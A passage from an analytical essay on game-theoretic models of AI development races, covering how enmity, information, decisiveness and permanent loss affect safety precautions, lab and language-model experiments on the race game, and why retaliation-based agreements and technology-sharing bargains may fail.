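Finally, suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To win, the follower would have to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. It would then get *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* for letting the leader win. The follower is not tempted as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses

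*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. The table shows the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, for µ = 1, where capability and precautions influence the score equally.

| Chance of disaster | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
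| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information is dangerous, and in every row the teams are safest when they know nothing. But in the middle row, where enmity is 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than two teams that know only their own. At an enmity of 1, knowing the rival's capability does more harm as capability becomes more important. If µ is 4, the chance of disaster is 0.08 when two teams know only their own capabilities and 0.23 when they also know each other's.

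Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot. When enmity is 0.5 and µ, the importance of capability, is 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because the strongest of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks with safety.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total is spread across more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe, which is the more usual conclusion. In their model, above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

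### Permanent loss as a form of enmity

In the 2013 model, enmity is the share of a success's value that a team loses when a rival achieves it instead, and it doesn't require hatred. A permanent loss can be treated as high enmity because it makes that share larger, but this is an interpretation, since the model doesn't include time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) support this interpretation in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, where they write that enmity can be high either because two states are already rivals or because losing would badly damage a state's security.

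The invented numbers from the first section show how large the effect could be. Arriving first was worth 24 there, and the loser ended up behind by 4.4 if the loss lasted five years and by 20 if it was permanent. If a disaster is worth 0, enmity is 4.4/24 in one case and 20/24 in the other. For two teams and a µ of 1, the formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| How long the loss lasts | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
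|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 0.18 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| For ever | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

If the teams know each other's capabilities, making the loss permanent more than triples the risk. The increase is smaller if each team knows only its own, mostly because the formula for that case gives a high risk even when little is at stake. At an enmity of zero, the formula would still give a risk of one third, although teams that don't care who wins have no reason to skimp on safety. The 0.44 figure is therefore probably too high.

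These results also depend on how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster left every team at −100 instead of 0, a permanent loss would be small by comparison. Enmity would fall from 0.83 to 0.16, and the risk with all capabilities known would fall from 0.60 to 0.15. A developer that fears permanent defeat but takes catastrophe seriously may therefore be more careful than one that fears a short setback and thinks catastrophe would do it little harm.

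### When knowing a rival's position helps

In the 2013 model, a team that is ahead by a hair always wins. Research is less predictable than that, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, as before, but a state whose performance is higher by *d* wins only with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If it is 0, a coin toss decides the winner. As it grows, the result approaches the 2013 model, in which the better performer always wins.

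Decisiveness (*m*) matters most when two states know they are evenly matched. If one of them cuts its safety level (*s*) by ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, where *e* is enmity. But the cut also lowers the state's expected payoff by ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of 2/(*em*), capped at 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

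| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with performance 0.1 higher | Safety level if evenly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 per cent | 1 |
| 6 | 65 per cent | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88 per cent | 0.11 |
| No luck at all | 100 per cent | 0 |

When states learn each other's capabilities, the race becomes safer if they are far apart and more dangerous if they are close. When the gap is wide, the follower has little to gain from taking fewer precautions, and the leader has room to be careful. In a race without luck and with an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.89, while a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.11.

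Which effect is larger on average depends on decisiveness. When it is low, luck plays a large part, and even evenly matched states have little reason to skimp on safety, so knowing about a close race does less harm. States that know only their own capabilities react less to luck because they can't tell whether they are in a close race, and the weak ones keep taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, values at which the 2013 formulas give almost the same risk (0.49) whether or not states know their rival's capability. They found that public information was safer below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

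This revises the 2013 claim considerably. Knowing a rival's capability is harmful mainly when small leads decide the race. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but no AI company is completely ignorant of what its models can do. The practical question is therefore whether companies and states should disclose their capabilities to each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with several historical cases. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the Americans had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have calmed that race. In 1957, however, the Soviet satellite Sputnik intensified a race by revealing that it was close. President Eisenhower had been content to let the American satellite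 programme run late, but after Sputnik he gave it new priority. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and they are clearer evidence that states sped up than that states gave up precautions.

The atomic bomb is a better example of changing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. As the estimates improved, American scientists began keeping their results secret, and the government spent much more. In 1940 nobody could have been sure that extra effort would produce a bomb first, but by 1942 it looked likely.

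AI may be moving in the same direction. The leading American companies publish test scores that are close together, which would be dangerous in a decisive race. So far, small leads have decided little because none of these companies has kept first place for long. But if AI research began to reinforce itself, as in the RAND model, a small lead could grow into a large one, making the race more decisive. Published comparisons that are harmless now could then encourage companies to take fewer safety precautions.

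Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since losing developers test and deploy AI too. If overall safety is the average of both states' safety levels, each state gets only half the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. With an enmity of 1, a µ of 1, no luck and no information, the chance of disaster rises from 0.50 to 0.75. When one state minds a disaster less than its rival does, it takes fewer precautions, and the rival then lowers its own because otherwise it would be more likely to lose.

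### Whether leaders or followers take more risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can wait until they understand their AI better, which teams in the 2013 model cannot do. Being able to wait changes which state is more dangerous.

Two states gradually learn about a technology, passing through three levels of knowledge. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy the technology safely. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1.

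Suppose the leader is at the second level and the follower at the first. The follower can deploy only a version it barely understands. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful version more safely. Helping it catch up might therefore reduce the danger, even though the race would become closer.

Whether a state deploys its technology before it is safe depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the follower's basic technology, meaning the chance that deploying it ends the race. If this product is small enough, neither state deploys anything until it is safe. In one example, the product must be 0.02 or less when deploying a well-understood version carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster. If the product is somewhat larger, the follower waits while it is behind but both states deploy once they are level, so a close race is more dangerous. If it is larger still, the follower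 risks deploying while it is behind and becomes more careful after catching up.

Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners who might take a shortcut. The runner most tempted to cheat is one who is behind but could still win by cheating, because a runner who is far behind gives up and one who is level with the leader can hope to win honestly. When a loss is permanent, enmity rises, and a state in this position becomes more likely to gamble. The leader may then also take more risk, to win before the follower causes a disaster.

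In the same model, safety research can unexpectedly make a disaster more likely overall. With an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster, but they hold back if the chance is above about 20 per cent. Research that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore have this effect, because the states would stop holding back. This is less of a concern when enmity is high, since the states would deploy the dangerous version anyway. The fear of permanent loss therefore makes a race more dangerous, but it also strengthens the case for making the most powerful systems safer.

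Economists who study patent races found that competitors put in more effort when the race is close than when one has a clear lead. Drew Fudenberg and his colleagues showed this in their 1983 paper on preemption and leapfrogging, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached similar conclusions. Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of public information fits this pattern, because both sides compete less intensely when they know the gap between them is wide. Reckless behavior by a follower fits the pattern less well.

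The difference probably comes from the cost of competing. A firm that is far behind in a patent race can save money by stopping its research, but an AI developer that is behind has already paid for its research, and releasing a system without further tests costs it nothing extra. It may therefore gamble on a chance of winning that would be too small to justify a new research programme. A reckless release can also hurt people outside the race, whereas a patent race mostly wastes the loser's money.

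### When developers copy whoever succeeds

All these models assume that developers can work out their best strategy, whereas evolutionary game theory assumes that they imitate whoever is doing well. Han and colleagues applied this approach to AI in a series of papers that includes *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019).

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes a basic model of the race in which some developers always take precautions and others never do. The unsafe developers work *s* times as fast but have a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out their gains. Developers compete in pairs, and whoever finishes first gets the prize, or they share it if they tie.

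Suppose the prize is much larger than any profit along the way. Two unsafe developers reach the shared prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Everyone is therefore better off with safe development if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

But unsafe development can still spread. A safe developer gets half a prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets a whole prize against a safe one and half a prize against another unsafe one, and gets it *s* times as soon if no disaster happens. If half of all developers are unsafe and the risk of disaster is *p*, unsafe developers do better on average than safe ones when 3*s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or *p* is less than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development spreads against everyone's interest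 when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent.

Neither condition depends on the size of the prize. Once the prize is much larger than ordinary profits, increasing it further has no effect, because an unsafe developer that causes a disaster loses exactly what it would have won. In the 2013 model, by contrast, making it worse to lose the race, relative to a disaster, always increases the risk. Higher stakes therefore increase the risk most when a developer does not bear all the losses from a disaster it causes.

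If the prize is very distant, ordinary profits matter more, and developers can be more cautious than is good for society. Cimpeanu and colleagues also found less unsafe development in networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few central firms. However, their simulations used between 100 and 1,024 developers, while only a handful of companies are competing to build the most advanced AI.

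### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race online. Each participant ran a company that competed with one other, and both chose safe or unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more each round. If the rival was unsafe, an unsafe choice earned 2 units and a safe one 0.6. If the rival was safe, they earned 2.4 and 1. The game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize.

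Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

These rules make an occasional unsafe choice very attractive, even in the 90 per cent group. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two companies that are always safe earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins the whole prize unless it has a setback, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so its expected earnings are about 99 units. If both are always unsafe, their expected earnings are about 7 units each.

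Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The groups faced a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and the researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in each of the others. The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with 60, and that people who liked gambling would take more risks in the race, but the data supported neither prediction.

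The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. If a rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a participant would also choose it were about 1.8 times as high. This fits the concern that one developer's carelessness makes others careless, but the experiment didn't assign rivals' choices at random, so it cannot prove that those choices caused the response.

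The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one full analysis, people who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, with a *p*-value of 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. In another, which left out first-round choices, it was 0.113. The result also applied to people who had just chosen safe development against a safe rival, while the estimate pointed the other way for those who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival. Unsafe choices move a company forward, so the effect of being ahead is hard to separate from the habits that put someone there.

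The experiment also cannot show whether higher stakes reduce precautions, because the prize was the same in every group. Older tournament experiments come closer to testing this. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in them often took more risk when the contest was more winner-take-all or when they had little chance of winning. But nobody in a laboratory faces permanent defeat. In the newer experiment, a setback also harmed only the person who took the risk, so participants had a stronger reason to be careful than a developer whose disaster would harm everyone. On the other hand, engineers, managers, lawyers and sometimes regulators review a real company's decision, and any of them may object.

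### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play this game, with each model playing both companies, and compared them with the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 per cent |
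| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 per cent |
| People | 56 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83 per cent |

Strategies differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12 and 15 per cent of the time whatever the risk. People varied much more from one another than runs of the same model did. The evolutionary model, at its standard settings, predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels. Claude Opus 5 came closer to that sharp switch than people did.

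When Pham and colleagues told AI models to act as executives with different appetites for risk, the share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no effect on their play. If companies used AI to advise them on a race, their instructions could therefore matter more than their choice of model.

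A model may play the game without understanding it. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. Qwen was not one of the seven models, and stronger models may do better. Changes that left the rules alone also affected Qwen's choices. For example, showing it the consequences of each move raised its share of unsafe choices from 52 to 61 per cent.

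The models did not clearly choose unsafe development more often as the number of players rose. With three, four and five players respectively, GPT-5-nano chose it 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this is a weak test of the 2013 prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

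### What one-shot models leave out

In the 2013 model and its extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each developer chooses its precautions once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium could be the end of a process in which every team lowers its safety a little, sees the others do the same and lowers it again. The model shows where that process ends but not how fast it happens, which determines whether governments or developers have time to stop it. It also leaves out the possibility that developers would avoid lowering their safety for fear of retaliation in later rounds, which the next section discusses.

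These models also assume that every precaution slows development. Some do, such as delaying a release for more tests. But work that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, and customers may avoid a company with a poor safety record. If safety helps a developer compete, the pressure to neglect it is weaker than the models predict. On the other hand, they probably understate the pressure by assuming that all teams agree on the danger. If teams disagree, the most optimistic one will take the fewest precautions and be the most likely to win.

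Enmity is also fixed at the start, although developers could change it, for instance by promising to share their winnings through a windfall clause. Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or µ for the AI industry, so a figure such as 0.67 is not an estimate of the real chance of disaster. The formulas are more useful for showing which changes would help. For example, in the 2013 model with no information, halving enmity raises safety exactly as much as halving the number of teams.

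## Why a permanent loss weakens agreements that rest on retaliation

If a developer takes fewer precautions, its rivals may later do the same. Fear of that response can make developers keep to an agreement even if no court will enforce it, but only if the rivals will still be able to respond.

### How retaliation keeps an agreement

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes tournaments in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. Tit for tat, a very simple program, won by cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Axelrod found the same behaviour in the trenches of the First World War, where British and German units that faced each other for weeks often held their fire because each could easily retaliate. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Oye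 asks when states can cooperate in this way with no authority above them.

The answer depends partly on how patient the two sides are. In each round, suppose that a side gets *R* if both comply, *T* (the temptation) if it cheats a rival that complies, and *P* if both cheat. Each side complies until the other cheats and then never complies again, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. With a discount factor of δ, complying for ever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

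δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Suppose each side earns 3 per round when both comply, 1 when both cheat, and 5 when it alone cheats. A cheater then gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round as the other side retaliates, so both sides comply if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If a round lasts a year, a company that discounts at 10 per cent a year has a discount factor of about 0.91, well above that threshold.

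The folk theorem shows only that such cooperation is possible. Always cheating is also an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't predict that two sides who always cheat will start to cooperate. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work...*, point out that although states deal with each other repeatedly, history shows cycles of peace, arms races and open conflict, with very little lasting disarmament.

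### When cheating might win for good

The formula assumes that the side that was cheated can still retaliate. Suppose instead that one round of cheating has a chance *q* of winning for good. A cheater that succeeds gets *T* in every later round, whatever its rival does, and a cheater that fails gets *P* as before. Cheating is now worth

*T* + δ[*qT* + (1 − *q*)*P*]/(1 − δ).

Complying is still worth *R*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and rearranging, we find that complying is at least as good if

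δ(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The left side used to be δ alone. It is smaller now because the threat of retaliation deters a cheater only to the extent that the rival will be able to retaliate. With the same payoffs, δ(1 − *q*) must be at least 0.5, so at a discount factor of 0.9, *q* can be at most 0.44. If *q* is above 0.5, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. Patience normally helps cooperation, but here it also makes a permanent victory more valuable. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore raises the limit on *q* only from 0.44 to 0.49.

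These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. They also set a permanent winner's payoff at only 5 a round, the same as somebody gets for cheating once. A leader whose advantage kept growing would get more. The table shows how the limit on *q* changes at a discount factor of 0.9.

| What a permanent winner gets each round | Largest *q* at which complying is best |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 |
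| 10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.04 |

In the last row, a chance of one in twenty-five is enough to make cheating worthwhile. An agreement could therefore fail even if everyone thought that a permanent victory was unlikely.

For AI today, *q* is probably very small. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each lost first place soon after taking it, so a few months of secret work at full speed probably wouldn't settle the race. But *q* would rise if advances in AI began to speed up AI research. *q* also depends on how long a cheater can go unnoticed, which the next section covers.

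### Breaking an agreement out of fear

A side that doesn't want to cheat may still break an agreement because it fears its rival will cheat. The threshold for *q* doesn't depend on how bad a permanent loss is, because a would-be cheater compares only its own rewards. But a side deciding whether to keep trusting its rival also has to consider the loss.

Suppose a side gets 0 in a round when it complies and its rival cheats. It believes the rival will either cheat now or comply for as long as the side does. If both cheat at once, assume neither wins for good and both get 1 from then on. The table shows how likely the rival must be to cheat before the side does better by cheating, again at a discount factor of 0.9.

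| Chance that cheating wins for good | Suspicion tolerated if a permanent loser gets 0 a round | Suspicion tolerated if a permanent loser gets −10 a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 0.2 | 76 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 0.4 | 26 per cent | 4 per cent |

If no one can win for good, a side can safely keep an agreement even with a rival it deeply distrusts, because being cheated sets it back little more than one bad round. In the bottom right-hand corner, a 5 per cent suspicion is enough to end the agreement, although both sides would still prefer to keep it. Each side's suspicion can also grow because it knows that the other's tolerance is just as low.

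James Fearon gives an extreme example in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Even if they expect to meet every day for years, tit for tat can't keep the peace, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

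Fearon applies this to states that gain by striking first. Suppose that country A wins a war 70 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 40 per cent if its rival B attacks first, and that war costs each side a tenth of the disputed benefit. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.6 of the benefit (0.7 − 0.1), and B only if A gets no more than 0.5 (0.4 + 0.1). No division satisfies both, although both would prefer an even split to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise. In general, no peaceful division can hold if the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

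Fearon doubts that a large first-strike advantage has often been the whole cause of a war. European leaders in July 1914 put great faith in striking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then, and they didn't argue that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. Such an advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle. New technology could still increase it. In the repeated model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024), a shift from an extreme advantage for defenders to an extreme advantage for attackers moves the states out of a peaceful equilibrium.

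Fearon is also sceptical of the milder case, in which each side would break the peace only because it expected the other to, since two or three governments should be able to resolve that by talking. This is reasonable for the pure assurance game, but talk is less useful in the example above. A side that planned to cheat would get 5 from a trusting rival and only 1 from a suspicious one, so it would offer the same reassurances as an honest side.

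### Known and unknown finish lines

Even when neither side can suddenly win for good, the threat of retaliation works only if there is another round in which to carry it out. If both sides know which round will be the last, neither has a reason to show restraint in that round. As the first section described, this removes the reason for restraint in each earlier round too, so the agreement never begins.

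Uncertainty about the end can prevent this. If every round has a chance *h* of being the last, there is no final round to reason back from. The next round counts for less because it might not happen, so the discount factor δ becomes δ(1 − *h*). With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agreement can survive if *h* is no more than 0.44. But a higher *h* lowers the chance of cheating winning for good that the agreement can tolerate. If *h* is 0.2, the largest tolerable chance falls from 0.44 to 0.31.

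The uncertainty about when the end will come also has to last. If both sides can tell that it is getting closer, *h* rises. If they can foresee the date on which *h* will pass the limit, that date works like a known last round. Neither side expects restraint from then on, so neither has a reason to show restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Developers that agree on roughly when AI will be able to take over AI research may therefore find it harder to keep an agreement than developers that have no idea.

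### Promises the leader will have no reason to keep

A leader could also promise the follower a share of the gains if it stops racing. Both could be better off, since they would avoid the expense and danger of the race. But once the follower can't catch up, the leader has no reason to keep its promise. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the offer and keeps racing. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

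An agreement can fail even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. Before the First World War, Germany and Austria-Hungary feared Russia's growing strength. Russia might have wished to promise that it would never press too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth making. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, whatever it had intended earlier, and Austria-Hungary would have had to accept it.

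Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when such bargains fail. Powell's cases are wars and other wasteful uses of power, but the same arithmetic applies to a race. Suppose two sides are dividing a benefit of 1 per round forever, which is worth 10 today at a discount factor of 0.9. By racing now, the leader could secure 5 of that 10 and the follower 4, so racing would waste the remaining 1. To keep the follower from racing, the leader has to offer it at least 4.

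The leader can hand over the whole of this round's benefit, which is worth 1. After that, the follower can count only on whatever the leader won't be able to take for itself. If the leader will be able to secure *M* from the next round onwards, the most it can credibly offer is

1 + 0.9(10 − *M*).

If *M* is 6, the offer comes to 4.6 and a deal is possible. If *M* is 9, it comes to 1.9, and the follower does better by racing while it still can. A leader whose position is improving this fast can't offer enough to stop the follower from racing, even if it sincerely wants a deal. In Powell's general result, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one round by more than the two sides would gain by avoiding the conflict. The same reasoning is behind preventive war, where the follower's alternative is to attack instead of race.

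The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell also discusses disputes over sources of power, such as territory. States can keep bargaining and never need to fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but they may fight if one small concession would cause a sudden jump in power. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. A lead in AI that grows slowly should therefore be easier to bargain over than one that might grow suddenly after a single breakthrough.

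In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could stake its reputation on a public promise, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other states normally punish broken promises in later dealings, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer care how they treated it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection to treaties, which depend largely on other countries' power to shun whoever breaks them.

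Spending money to show good faith doesn't help much either. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it is too strong to stop, so it would pay the same amount. A deposit that the leader would forfeit by breaking its word is more promising, because it reduces the gain from doing so. But the deposit would have to be worth more to the leader than dominating everyone else, and a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial after AI had multiplied the leader's economy.

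The United States could also try to build AI that refuses to help attack other countries' sovereignty. No one yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. Rivals would have to check that the AI behaved as promised, that no secret system existed without the same limits, and that the AI would never help build a successor without them. They would also have to worry that the next elected government might want something different.

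Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the follower doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy a rival. If the follower gives each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it sees a one-in-eight chance of being destroyed. A modest promise that halved the chance of the United States using its advantage this way would reduce the overall risk to one in sixteen, which might be enough to prevent a desperate response. If the follower expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to hold until then. Weak promises are therefore most useful while permanent loss is still a remote possibility.

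### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes solve a commitment problem by giving away part of its new strength. In earlier balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave those rivals less reason to attack. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower stops competing for the most powerful technology. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Trager's page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists no later version, so its numerical results call for some caution.

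In the model, two states choose in each round whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings a steady benefit. The leader gets all of it if only the leader has the discovery, and the two states split it if both do. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI. In every later round, the state that made it gains and the other loses, and neither can change this.

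Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts research, both race from then on. If both keep to the agreement, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

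In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each round, and each new discovery by the leader has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. Winning has a payoff of 1 a round and losing a payoff of −4. The table adds the follower's chance of winning an open race, calculated from these rules.

| Discoveries by which the follower trails | Its chance of winning a race | Result |
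|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 per cent | The follower prefers to race |
| 2 | 24 per cent | Both keep the agreement |
| 3 | 17 per cent | The leader prefers not to share |

Stafford and Trager describe a "Goldilocks effect", in which the leader shares its technology and the follower holds back only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to stop competing. If it is three discoveries behind, the leader is safe enough to keep its technology to itself, and a follower that gets nothing has no reason to hold back.

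The agreement depends on high stakes. If defeat lowers the loser's payoff by 1 a round instead of 4, the follower would accept a deal at any distance, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share anything. The prospect of a painful permanent loss can therefore support this kind of agreement if the leader feels threatened.

The Goldilocks effect doesn't apply everywhere in the model. When ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits, a follower that is far enough behind gives up on its own. When they bring somewhat larger benefits and accidents are costly, the leader may share even with a distant follower, to keep it from causing accidents. When ordinary discoveries are very valuable, the states can't reach a deal whatever the gap between them, because both want to go on making and keeping discoveries. The leading AI companies are now worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which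 is a reason to take this last case seriously.

Paying the follower often fails where sharing discoveries works. If the leader pays but keeps its discoveries, the gap grows until the follower can't usefully return to the race, and the payments stop. The follower would have to break the deal shortly before that point. The leader knows this and would break it earlier still, so the deal unravels like an agreement with a known last round. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Under *The IAEA Solution*, by contrast, the follower can always threaten to resume racing, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. Money does work in some cases, mainly when discoveries come slowly.

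If a leader in AI let a follower use its best model over the internet, that access would be more like money than like shared knowledge, because the leader could switch it off at any time. If the leader instead shared the model's weights or training methods, the follower could still compete if the agreement broke down.

The agreement can work despite some secrecy. In one extension of the model, the follower can do hidden research, which is detected only if it causes an accident. For some parameter values, the follower still prefers to comply, particularly if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely. In another extension, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader must hand over one discovery every few rounds. This can work too, although a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing to hand over, and the follower will then think the leader is cheating.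 Even so, Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements would need some way to detect cheating on a large scale.

Information also has better effects in their model than in the 2013 race model from the previous section, because states that can see each other's behaviour can punish cheating, which is impossible in a race with only one round. But knowing exactly how much more work would win the race is still dangerous.

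The bargain's main weakness is that the leader doesn't share the last discovery, so the follower agrees in advance to lose the race for transformative AI and accept the consequences permanently. It might agree to this if the loss were limited or far in the future, but it probably wouldn't if it expected to lose its independence. In the model, each new discovery also has the same chance of being the last, so the follower never sees the end approaching. If it could, it would have a reason to start racing while it still had a chance. The model also lets the follower return to research at full speed at any time, but a real country that had stopped for five years would have lost many of its researchers, which would weaken its threat to resume.

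Sharing is also risky for the leader. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even joint work on safety could advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or let someone plant a hidden flaw in shared systems. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model a leader and a follower that arm against each other, and find that fear of future conflict can make transferring technology with military uses undesirable.

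### The nuclear precedent

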